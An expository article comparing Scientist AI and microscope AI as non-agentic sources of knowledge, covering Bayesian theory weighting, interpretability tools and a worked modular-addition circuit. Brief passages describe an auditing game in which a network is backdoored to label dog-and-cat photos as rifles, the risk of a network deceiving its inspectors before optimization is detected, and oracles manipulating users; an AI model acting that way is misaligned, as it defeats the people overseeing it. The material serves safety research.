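# Stated theories or opened networks: Scientist AI and microscope AI compared as sources of knowledge

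## Two ways of getting knowledge out of a learning machine

Scientist AI and microscope AI are two proposals for getting knowledge from powerful artificial intelligence (AI) without building a system that pursues goals in the world. Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators, would state explanatory hypotheses and estimate the probability of answers to questions. In microscope AI, an idea from the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah, engineers train a network to predict data. People then inspect the inside of the network, rather than use its outputs, to find out what it has learned about the world.

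### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A network that recognises handwritten digits might take its input from MNIST, a standard collection that stores each image as 784 numbers. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the input to the next. After training, the weights stay the same, while the activations change with every image. Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) describes the middle or "hidden" layers as warping the data until the classes become easy to separate, and calls each layer's version of the data a representation.

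Training sets a network's weights, usually starting from random values. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Often the right answer is a part of the data that the program has held back, such as the next word of a text, so this training by prediction needs no human labels. It can still produce a surprising amount of structure in the network. A network trained on a language task typically gives each word a position in a space of a couple of hundred dimensions. When Olah plotted such positions, cities, foods and parts of the body each gathered in their own region.

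Engineers can print out every weight of the finished network, but the numbers come without names or comments. Even in a toy network trained on MNIST, a single hidden layer of a hundred neurons has 78,400 weights. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah pointed out that no human knows how to write a program that classifies images, yet people can train a network that does it. The trained network is, in a sense, that program, but its makers cannot read it. He estimated that the largest piece of a network anyone had carefully understood by then had about 50,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Interpretability research tries to close this gap by explaining a network's behaviour through what its weights and activations represent and compute.

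### Hypotheses and their probabilities

The vocabulary of Scientist AI comes from Bayesian statistics, a way of revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone wakes up, sees wet grass and wonders whether it rained. Before she looked outside, she gave rain a probability of 20%, which is the prior. Wet grass has a probability of 90% if it rained and 10% if it did not, since a neighbour may have run a sprinkler. These are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence if each hypothesis is true. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.18 for rain (0.2 × 0.9) and 0.08 for no rain (0.8 × 0.1). Dividing 0.18 by the total of 0.26 gives about 69%, which is the posterior, the probability of rain given the wet grass.

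The rain in this story is a latent variable, something unobserved that she assumed to explain what she did observe. Scientific theories contain many such variables, and so do ordinary explanations of why people say what they say.

The same arithmetic works for whole theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Scientist AI, gives each theory a weight proportional to its prior times its likelihood. The prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down, so if two theories fit the data equally well, the shorter one gets far more weight. To answer a question, the ideal reasoner averages the predictions of all the theories by posterior weight, rather than using only the best theory. If the road outside would be wet with probability 95% after rain and 5% otherwise, the woman at the window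 should expect a wet road with a probability of about 67%, which is lower than the 95% she would get from her favourite theory, that it rained, alone.

Exact calculation of this kind soon becomes impossible. Wet grass could come from snow, sleet or a burst pipe, each in many varieties, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of details the question leaves out. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training neural networks to approximate the answers. This means Scientist AI also contains networks that are opaque in the way just described.

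### Agents, oracles and tools

An agent observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. Bengio and colleagues break agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system), each of which comes in degrees. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their account, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially counts one class double does. They hold that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they fear, including an irreversible loss of human control. They call a system without that combination "non-agentic", and their own design aims to remove goal-directedness and minimize affordances.

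By the same standard, a language model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed either. This matters for microscope AI, which relies on such a predictive network. But the property is easy to lose. Bengio and colleagues note that further training on human approval typically gives the model goals, and that even without this training, a user can write a goal into the prompt and carry out the model's output.

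Writers on AI safety often group oracles and tools together as the alternative to agents. An oracle answers questions, and a tool produces useful output for a person to act on. Scientist AI belongs in this group, and the 2025 paper likens the design to earlier work on AI oracles. Microscope AI does not, because its usefulness is not meant to come from its output.

### The two proposals

Olah's idea is the older one. In January 2015, while an intern at Google, he argued in *Visualizing Representations* that people could use neural networks to look at data much as astronomers use a telescope to look at the sky, learning something about the telescope but more about the stars. One of his examples concerned the data. Directions in the space of word meanings tracked differences such as gender, and the words furthest in the masculine direction tended to concern the military, leadership and sports,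 which reflects the texts and the culture behind them. Another example concerned the network itself. When he plotted the internal summaries that an English-to-French translation network makes of whole sentences, he was surprised to find that the first word of the sentence dominated them. The name "microscope AI" reached AI safety researchers through Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which grew out of long exchanges with Olah but is presented as Hubinger's own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas.) Hubinger explains the proposal with Google Translate. Used as a tool, it outputs a translation. Its network also contains a great deal of implicit knowledge about how languages work, and a microscope AI would be an interface that opened this knowledge to a linguist. People could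 then use the insights to decide how to act. Olah, as Hubinger reports, thought microscopes unlikely to compete with agents and placed most of his hopes for interpretability elsewhere, chiefly in auditing systems before their release. Two years later he still told 80,000 Hours that the idea was harder to achieve than an agent or an oracle and "probably less competitive", though he found it beautiful.

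Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal and the research institute Mila, introduced Scientist AI in a February 2025 paper with twelve co-authors. The paper describes two components: a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer. Bengio and colleagues want the system to speed up scientific research, check the proposed actions of AI agents for danger, and help people build more capable systems safely. Unlike microscope AI, Scientist AI soon had its own organisation. On June 3, 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that developed inside Mila and started with a technical team of more than 15 researchers. In its launch statement, LawZero (2025) promised truthful answers "based on transparent externalized reasoning". Under Olah's plan for microscope AI, people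 would instead study reasoning that has not been externalised.

### The older dispute

Statisticians were arguing about a similar choice well before either proposal. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described two cultures among statisticians. Members of the first assume that a particular kind of process produced their data, write it as an equation with a few unknown quantities, and draw their conclusions from the fitted equation. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture. He sided with the second, having spent thirteen years as a consultant to clients who wanted working answers.

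Breiman complained that people easily confuse a readable model with nature. Conclusions from a fitted equation describe the equation's mechanism, and they may be wrong about nature if the equation models it badly. The data also usually doesn't single out one equation. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty, and many of the resulting equations may fit almost equally well while differing on which predictors matter. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. It also occurs in neural networks. He once trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy, each giving a different picture.

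Breiman recommended going for accuracy first and trying to understand afterwards. In one of his examples, the task was to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients would survive, using 19 measurements for each. Logistic regression, a standard readable model, erred in 17.4% of cases. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and which Breiman graded F for interpretability, erred in 12.3%. He then scrambled one measurement at a time and recorded how much worse the forest became. Measurements 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either one alone erred in 14.3% of cases. The regression coefficients had pointed to measurements 7 and 11 instead, but a regression on only those two erred in 22.9% of cases, more than the 20.6% one would get by predicting that everybody survives. Here the opaque model was the better source of information about the disease. But because Breiman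 only disturbed the forest's inputs and watched its outputs, he learned which measurements mattered and very little about how, which microscope AI aims to uncover as well.

Accuracy does not settle whether a model describes data or the process that generated it. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, recalled in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he had at first taken Breiman to be drawing this distinction, although Breiman's paper did not explicitly use the word "cause". Scientist AI is meant to produce causal models, which describe the generating process.

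The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the case against opening black boxes after the fact in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She urged researchers to build models that people can read from the start. Her main target was the common practice of fitting a simpler model to imitate an opaque one and calling the imitation an explanation. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, she argued, because if it matched the original everywhere, it could replace the original. It can also match the original's predictions for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history can appear to use race, because both correlate with race in the data.

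Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use, takes more than 130 factors, and she reported that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped the team find errors in the data and so predict better. This evidence is strong, but it applies mostly to tables whose columns already mean something. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some readability in there too without losing accuracy. In a footnote to *Visualizing Representations*, Olah had doubted that models people really understand could get very far. He argued, though not as a proof, that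 if such a model could solve visual recognition, people would understand visual recognition, and they do not.

Scientist AI partly fits Rudin's approach, because it is supposed to put its theories into readable form from the beginning, and microscope AI partly fits Breiman's, because it puts prediction first and understanding second. But Scientist AI would use neural networks to write the theories and estimate the probabilities, so Rudin's worry about separate explanations of an opaque model may still apply. Olah, for his part, hopes to recover the network's own computation, in something like readable code, rather than build a second model that imitates it. Even that would explain a model, and Rudin insists that explaining how a model works is different from explaining how the world works. Olah's proposal depends on getting from the first kind of explanation to the second.

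### The questions between them

- Does a network that predicts well contain a theory of its subject at all, and under what conditions?
- When a Scientist AI states a hypothesis, does the hypothesis match the computation that produced its probabilities?
- How much would interpretability have to improve before either proposal could work, and can researchers turn what they find in a network into equations, programs or sentences?
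- Is it easier for a system to mislead people through the statements it produces or through the internals they inspect?
- How much can human readers take in, by either route, and would theories that go beyond present human science still be comprehensible to them once somebody had written them down?

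## What Scientist AI would state

Bengio and his collaborators have published two designs for Scientist AI, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In both, the system's product is a theory that people can read. Explicit theory output means a set of statements that meets four conditions:

- Each statement is in natural language, mathematics or code, and is either true or false.
- At least one statement is about a latent variable.
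- The output indicates which statements depend on which, normally as causes and effects.
- Every statement has a probability.

A weather app that shows a 70% chance of rain gives no theory, because it gives no reason for the number. A language model's essay about tomorrow's weather gives reasons, but usually no probabilities for them. The probabilities the model computes are for the next word, so "It will rain tomorrow" and "Expect a wet day tomorrow" may get very different probabilities even though they forecast the same event. Bengio and colleagues wanted the 2025 design to compute the probabilities of events, because these can be combined in an argument. For example, if one claim is 90% likely and a second is 80% likely given the first, the probability that both are true is 72%.

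An output can meet the four conditions, and so count as explicit, even if its statements do not match the computation behind the probabilities or are hard for a person to follow.

### The 2025 design

The world model in the 2025 design is a neural network that generates theories. Each sample from it is a piece of a causal model, consisting of some statements about things in the world, their truth values, and which of them directly cause which. Over many samples, each theory should appear in proportion to its posterior probability, so a theory with a posterior of 30% should make up about 30% of the samples. Someone who samples repeatedly therefore sees the competing explanations and how strongly the data favours each one.

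Such a network can't learn from examples as an image generator does, because nobody has a collection of theories in their correct proportions. Engineers can only compute a score for each theory they test, which is its prior times its likelihood. To turn these scores into probabilities, they would have to divide by the total score of all possible theories, and there are too many to add up. Bengio and colleagues propose using generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects with a frequency proportional to their score and do not need the total.

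Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping a mountain range with only an altimeter. Each spot on the map is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The network can measure the altitude at its current spot and estimate the terrain nearby, but it may never reach some of the mountains, and it would then give too little probability to the good theories there. The researchers suggest supplying every theory that human scientists have already proposed, which would at least stop the system from missing those. The network may also find roughly the right place but get the details wrong, so that the parts of a theory do not quite fit together. To account for this, the researchers suggest estimating the network's error and putting confidence intervals around its probabilities.

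The second component, the inference machine, takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. It is another neural network, which learns to approximate the weighted average over all theories. Much of its training data can be synthetic. The world model generates a case, including its hidden causes, and the inference machine learns to infer the answer from the facts in the question.

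Bengio and colleagues draw an analogy with the board game Go. The rules fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, became better than any human because it could practise on games generated from the rules. A compact world model might likewise provide unlimited practice in answering questions. The analogy makes the proposal look somewhat more promising than it should, because AlphaGo's programmers knew the rules in advance. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has generally done less well where a system has to learn the rules from data. They hope that considering many theories will help, since a system that relies on a single learned model will repeat that model's mistakes.

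Scientist AI would also suggest experiments. An experiment is informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. To estimate this, the system would pick a candidate experiment, sample a relevant theory, and sample a result as if that theory were true. After many rounds it would have enough data to train one network that estimates how informative an experiment is, and another that proposes informative experiments. People would carry out the proposed experiments and add the results to the system's data. Having several stated theories helps here, because a system with only one would have no alternatives for an experiment to distinguish.

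### Claims and facts in the 2026 design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more mathematical version of the design and focus much more on the data. Every variable is the truth value of one valid statement, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is not a valid statement because it is neither true nor false. They also exclude "Red is the best color" because it expresses a preference. Adding context can turn either into a valid statement. For example, it is true or false that a certain person said "Hello!".

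Before training, a process called contextualization would rewrite all the raw data as records of two kinds. A communication act records that someone said something, along with the source, venue and date. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Most text, including the theories in scientific papers, would become communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society claims in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The record of this claim is true because the society did make it. Whether the Earth accelerates upward is a separate, latent variable. The system should give upward acceleration a negligible probability because it does not fit the rest of the data.

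Scientist AI is meant to learn from false text without treating it as true. A network trained to continue human writing learns what people would write next. Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt does not help much because, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, people who have promised to tell the truth also lie and make mistakes, and the training data includes what they wrote. Scientist AI would instead try to explain why someone wrote a statement. One possible cause is that the statement is true, and others are the author's intentions.

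Outside mathematics and the sciences, nearly everything in the data would be a communication act, so the system would see few plain facts during training. Someone who later asks whether "compound C has property P" wants to know about the compound, but the network might have learned to treat the sentence as a question about what people say. Bengio and colleagues (2026) therefore require that whenever the system explains a communication act asserting X, the truth of X must be among the explanatory variables. They expect the network to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many records at once, including measurements, translations and reports by people who never met. But a popular myth can also explain many reports, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the data contains measurements that would distinguish the two. Bengio and colleagues present their expectation as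 an assumption that needs empirical testing.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The part of the 2026 design that returns probabilities is the Predictor, with the symbol Q. Given a statement y and a context x, it returns Q(y|x), an estimate of the posterior probability

P<sub>n</sub>(y|x) = P<sub>0</sub>(y|x, D<sub>n</sub>).

P<sub>0</sub> is the prior, and D<sub>n</sub> is the dataset of n contextualized records. Q(y|x) estimates how probable y is given the context and all the training data. The training objective must reach its minimum only when Q equals this posterior for every question, and training must never reward the Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world (consequence invariance). Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that it is calibrated and does not answer strategically. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or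 a bad prior.

The Predictor can answer in two ways. On the direct route, the question goes through the network once and a number comes out. Bengio and colleagues call this "system 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. "System 2", his name for slow and deliberate thinking, is their label for the explained route. It works as follows:

1. A trained model called the Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that may be relevant to the question. It can also propose a structure for them, such as a chain of causes.
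2. The Predictor estimates how probable each statement is, and the system draws truth values at random according to these probabilities.
3. The Predictor estimates the probability of y as if those truth values were correct.
4. The system repeats this for several draws or several sets of statements, and returns the average.

This is Monte Carlo averaging, which replaces a sum over an unmanageable number of possibilities with an average over a random sample of them. It helps in the same way a good proof sketch helps a mathematician who is unsure whether a conjecture is true, because she can judge the steps one by one and may then be more confident about the whole. Along with the number, the system can return the statements that the Explainer proposed, which Bengio and colleagues call an explanation trace. This trace is the explicit theory output of the 2026 design. A separate program called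 the scaffold can withhold an answer if the Predictor's own estimate of harm is too high.

In the 2025 design, the world model generated theories, and how often it generated each one reflected that theory's probability. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor assigns every probability. LawZero describes this in its summary of a non-technical overview as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The mathematics of the 2026 paper still includes complete causal models, which are programs that specify how every variable depends on its causes. But the Explainer proposes only a few statements for each question, so users would get their theory of a subject in pieces that someone would have to put together.

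### An illustration with three drug reports

Suppose a new drug has a prior probability of 0.2 of working (all numbers here are invented). A study comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.3 if it does not. Three journals have each printed a positive report. Contextualization represents these as three communication acts, each with its authors, journal and date. Someone then asks the system whether the drug works.

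If the reports are independent, three positive results have a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the drug works and 0.3³ = 0.027 if it does not. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.2 × 0.512 = 0.1024 and 0.8 × 0.027 = 0.0216. The posterior probability that the drug works is 0.1024 divided by the total of 0.1240, or about 0.83.

We can now add a latent variable for whether all three reports repeat a single study. Suppose the prior probability that they do is 0.5, whether or not the drug works. If they do, there is only one result, so the probability of three positive reports is 0.8 if the drug works and 0.3 if it doesn't. There are now four combinations to consider, depending on whether the drug works and whether the reports repeat a single study.

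| Does the drug work? | Do the reports share a source? | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.0512 | 0.195 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.0800 | 0.305 |
| No | No | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.027 = 0.0108 | 0.041 |
| No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.1200 | 0.458 |

The four products add up to 0.2620, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The products in the two rows where the drug works add up to 0.1312, so the posterior probability that it works falls from 0.83 to about 0.50.

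In the table, the probability that the reports share a source also rises from 0.50 to 0.76 (0.305 + 0.458), although nobody has yet compared them. It rises because three positive reports are more likely if they come from one study (an overall probability of 0.40) than if they come from independent studies (0.124).

A doctor can do little with the number 0.50 alone. She would get the same number for an unstudied drug with a prior of one half. The statement "the reports share a source" is much more useful, because she can check it by comparing the patient numbers, dates and trial registrations, which might take an afternoon. If the reports do share a source, the probability that the drug works falls to 0.40 (0.16/0.40). If they are independent, it returns to 0.83. A fourth, independent study would also help, moving the probability to about 0.73 if positive and 0.22 if negative, but somebody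 would have to run a trial.

The answer of 0.50 is an average over the two explanations. The reports share a source with probability 0.76, in which case the drug works with probability 0.40, and they are independent with probability 0.24, in which case it works with probability 0.83. On the explained route, the system would approximate this average by sampling. On the direct route, a well-trained Predictor might also return 0.50 if it had learned from other records that medical reports often repeat each other, but it would not give the doctor a reason for the number.

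The 2026 design does not guarantee that the useful statement will appear. Since the reports claim that the drug works, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements, but it does not have to consider where the reports came from. If it never proposes a shared source, and the Predictor treats the reports as independent, the doctor will read a tidy explanation with an answer of 0.83.

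### The opaque part

Anyone can check the drug example because its four starting numbers are given, but a real Scientist AI would have to estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the inference machine's intuitive answer to a particular question "will generally remain uninterpretable", as it would with a human expert. A physicist can state the laws that govern flowing water, but when she fills a glass she relies on quick judgements that she may not be able to put into words. Bengio and colleagues add that such intuitive answers are often the more precise ones.

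Questions seldom come with all the relevant causes, so the system usually can't answer by simply applying the causal model it has stated. Under the Scientist AI proposal, the causal structure should be readable, but the machinery that draws conclusions from it need not be as readable.

Their remedy is to let users question the system. A doctor who wondered why the probability of a shared source was 0.76 could ask, and might learn that two of the reports give the same number of patients. She could then ask why that matters, much as scientists question each other in peer review. Each further answer would be explicit, but its probabilities would again come from the network. Questioning therefore breaks a large opaque judgement into smaller ones. That can be enough when a person can look up the answer to a small step, such as a patient count, but it helps less when every step calls for expert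 judgement. The added explanations also may or may not describe what the network actually did to reach its first answer.

Even the ranking of the readable theories depends on the network. Scoring a theory requires the probability of the data if that theory is true, and for a large theory nobody can calculate this exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect that the inference machine may have to estimate it. They acknowledge that a theory whose consequences are hard to compute will tend to get too low a score. They see this as one reason why science needs chemistry as well as quantum physics, whose equations take too much computation to solve for large molecules. So a correct theory could rank low because the network is bad at working out its consequences.

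Some of the theories might be opaque too. The 2025 design allows a causal mechanism to contain a complicated numerical formula. As a last resort, the system could state the parameters of a specialised machine-learning model. Such a theory would be explicit, because every parameter would be written out, but no easier to understand than any other trained network. Bengio and colleagues expect the preference for short theories to make such cases rare.

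Finally, the Predictor may contain knowledge that never reaches the Explainer's statements. Bengio and colleagues (2026) accept that the network's hidden layers could hold conclusions that do not show up in its answers, or internal representations that cannot be put into sentences. Users of Scientist AI would miss this knowledge, which is part of what someone taking the microscope AI approach would inspect the network to find.

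### What exists so far

LawZero's research page lists no experiment with a trained Scientist AI. The only experiment it lists used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers blanked out some of a model's activations at one sentence or added random noise to them, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could do this easily, often with perfect accuracy. The result may bear on whether a model can notice that it is in training, but the experiment did not test stated theories. On the same page, LawZero calls Scientist AI's predictions "transparent, auditable and verifiable", which for now describes the design's aims.

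The 2026 paper sets requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. This is a large gap because every later step depends on the rewritten data. Somebody has to decide, for example, what counts as a direct measurement. A blood pressure reading in a published table is a measurement, but it is also something that someone reported. Bengio and colleagues want the process to treat such data as communication acts in most cases, and they leave it to its designers to give some scientific statements factual status. They expect occasional errors and recommend checks on data quality. Text that deliberately imitates the form of a measurement would be a harder case, and they set aside the problem of data chosen to manipulate the system.

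More work exists on sampling theories. Bengio and colleagues cite earlier studies in which GFlowNets generated causal models and sampled them approximately from the posterior. But they wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories that covered a single domain and were short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to write. Researchers had not shown that the methods scale up. Writing a theory of a disease that introduces quantities nobody has measured is much harder than sampling a small causal diagram of a few measured quantities.

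A full test of the Predictor would be expensive because it must be trained from scratch. Starting from an existing language model would bring along the habit of imitating people. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that training from scratch on contextualized data need not reduce predictive ability, because contextualization adds information about sources and removes none. In principle, one could still recover ordinary next-word predictions. They have not tested this. Their general claims about accuracy apply in the limit of ever more data and computation, so they do not show how good the explanations would be at any affordable size. A cheaper first step would be to train an existing language model further with the new objective and data, then compare it with ordinary models. In 2025 the team already had a similar short-term plan to turn an existing model into a safety filter that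 explains its risk estimates.

Bengio and colleagues also propose tests of whether the system's statements have their intended meaning. Researchers could read samples from the Explainer, and ask the Predictor both whether X is true and whether a certain person would say X. They could also check that its answers stay the same when they translate or rephrase a question, and that it does not accept both a claim and its opposite. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the July statement announcing the paper, mentions these tests but reports no results. In it, LawZero says it expects the system to generate hypotheses for researchers in medicine, climate science and other fields.

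## What microscope AI would read

A microscope AI would not state any theories, so its users would have to put what they found inside the network into words themselves. In 2020, a year after his post on Olah's views, Hubinger described the proposal as two steps:

1. Train a predictive network on the data you want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't performing any optimization, meaning an internal search for whatever best serves some goal.
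2. Use the tools to find out what the network has learned about the data, and let that knowledge guide human decisions.

### Oracles, audits and heat maps

Suppose biologists have a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They use it as an oracle when they enter a sequence and work with the predicted shape, and as a microscope when they study its weights and activations to find out why proteins fold as they do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by 29 researchers, gives protein folding as an example of a subject that people might learn about this way.

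Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, counts microscope AI as a kind of oracle, since people use it to answer their questions. He thinks its important safety property is that the network does not model the effects of its own outputs, which he says rules out manipulation. An oracle may or may not have this property, but an agent can't, because even a robot vacuum has to predict what its motor commands will do. Byrnes thinks the only way to get it is to keep the user interface out of the training objective and have people build it separately. Interpretability tools seem to him about as good an interface as any. The safety property he describes is close to consequence invariance in the 2026 Scientist AI design.

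Auditing uses the same tools for a different purpose. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it labels any photo with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. A researcher who finds it learns how the network was altered, but nothing about dogs, cats or rifles. Users of microscope AI want to learn what the network has got right about its subject.

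Many explanation tools explain one prediction at a time. When a network flags an X-ray, for instance, they can produce a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the decision. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between asking why a network made a particular decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. Microscope AI has to answer the broader question, because knowledge about a disease should also apply to patients nobody has examined yet.

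### Hubinger's conditions

Hubinger's proposal requires that people can train strong predictors whose internals contain useful knowledge, and that they can extract that knowledge with reasonable effort. He thought the training would probably work, given the success of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but he was less sure about the extraction. Olah set a demanding standard for extraction. The readable code he hoped for would have to cover the entire network, even if it was as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system.

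The check for optimization raises a harder problem, because optimization and prediction may be inseparable. A network that predicts a chess player's next move has to estimate which moves are good, and it may do so by searching for the best one. The same applies to any world model that can identify the best action for someone. Hubinger concluded that a "pure" world model would have to exclude such questions, answer them without optimization, or have some other feature that makes them safe. Even if a clear distinction exists, the tools would have to detect optimization before the network became able to deceive its inspectors.

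Byrnes's property seems easier to satisfy than a ban on all optimization. A network could search for good chess moves to predict what a player will do, without choosing its own outputs for their effects. But someone would have to show that its search covered only the player's choices.

Finally, the job must be one that people can do if they understand more. Hubinger ruled out tasks that need fine motor control, as well as frequent decisions that are each worth too little to justify paying a person. He was more hopeful about running a company or directing AI research, where a few very good decisions matter and keeping a person involved costs relatively little. Microscope AI might also teach people how to build other systems safely, and those systems could do the remaining tasks.

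### Four ways of reading a network

A meteorologist who wanted to learn from a network that predicts tomorrow's weather from today's measurements would have four main methods.

She could begin with a **probe**, a small classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from the network's activations. To test whether the network represents approaching storm fronts, she would label several thousand days as "front" or "no front", run the network on each day's measurements and record the activations. She would then train the probe to predict her labels from these activations. Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. If a linear probe also predicts the labels accurately on new days, she has found a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to fronts.

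However, she can only find concepts that she already has and can define well enough to label, which is a serious limitation if she hopes to discover something new. A probe also detects only correlation, so it may find information about fronts that the activations carry but the network never uses for its forecast.

A **sparse autoencoder** works without her labels. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that is meant to separate them. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from the rest. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and the use of few active features. The meteorologist would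 then look at the days when a given feature was strongest and try to identify what they have in common. If no textbook has a name for that pattern, she may have found something new.

She gets a dictionary of features, and its contents depend partly on the size and training data she chose. In a larger dictionary, a single feature for cats may split into features for Siamese and Persian cats. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a language model's general training text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats have one. The dictionary leaves out how the features are arranged relative to each other, how the network's weights compute them, and any part of the activations that the decoder fails to rebuild.

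To find out whether the network uses a feature, she can change its activations, which is called an **intervention**. In an ablation, she sets some activations to zero or to their average value and lets the network finish its calculation. In activation patching, she replaces them with activations from another input. For example, she could run the network on data from a calm day but insert the "front" activations from a stormy one. If the forecast changes to rain, those activations influence it.

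An intervention shows that a component matters, but not what it computes. It can also miss a component that matters, because other parts of the network sometimes take over when it is disabled.

**Circuit tracing** combines these methods to explain a whole computation. Researchers choose a task and treat the network as a graph, with components such as neurons or sparse-autoencoder features as its nodes and their influences on each other as its edges. They use interventions to find the circuit, which is the set of nodes and edges that matter for the task. Then they guess what each one does, test the guesses with experiments, and revise them until they fit the results. Finally, they check whether the circuit behaves like the full network, includes anything unnecessary, or omits anything important. The meteorologist might learn that the network combines falling pressure and a change of wind into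 a "front" feature, which raises the predicted probability of rain.

A circuit comes closest to explaining how the network reaches its forecast, but only for a task that people have picked out. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match the network's average behaviour on a task and still describe individual cases poorly. Programs can now find the relevant parts of a network, but working out how those parts function together still takes much human guesswork. How far the results can be trusted depends on how good the tools are.

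### Addition modulo 113

Researchers have read one small network almost completely. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It quickly got those right while still failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, so it must have learned more than a table of answers.

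Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around circles:

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of two points on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines the two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
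3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up each answer's scores over the five frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

For a = 100, b = 30 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113. Multiplying by w gives 2πk, which is k full turns, and the cosine of any whole number of turns is 1, the highest possible value. The answer 17 therefore gets the top score at every frequency. At frequency 14, for example, 100 lies 0.389 of a turn around the circle (ignoring full turns) and 30 lies 0.717. These add up to 1.106 turns, which is the same position as 0.106, where 17 lies.

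One frequency would not be enough. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Its scores at the other four frequencies are −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, so its total is only 1.40, compared with 5 for the answer 17. (The real network does not weight the frequencies exactly equally, as this calculation does.)

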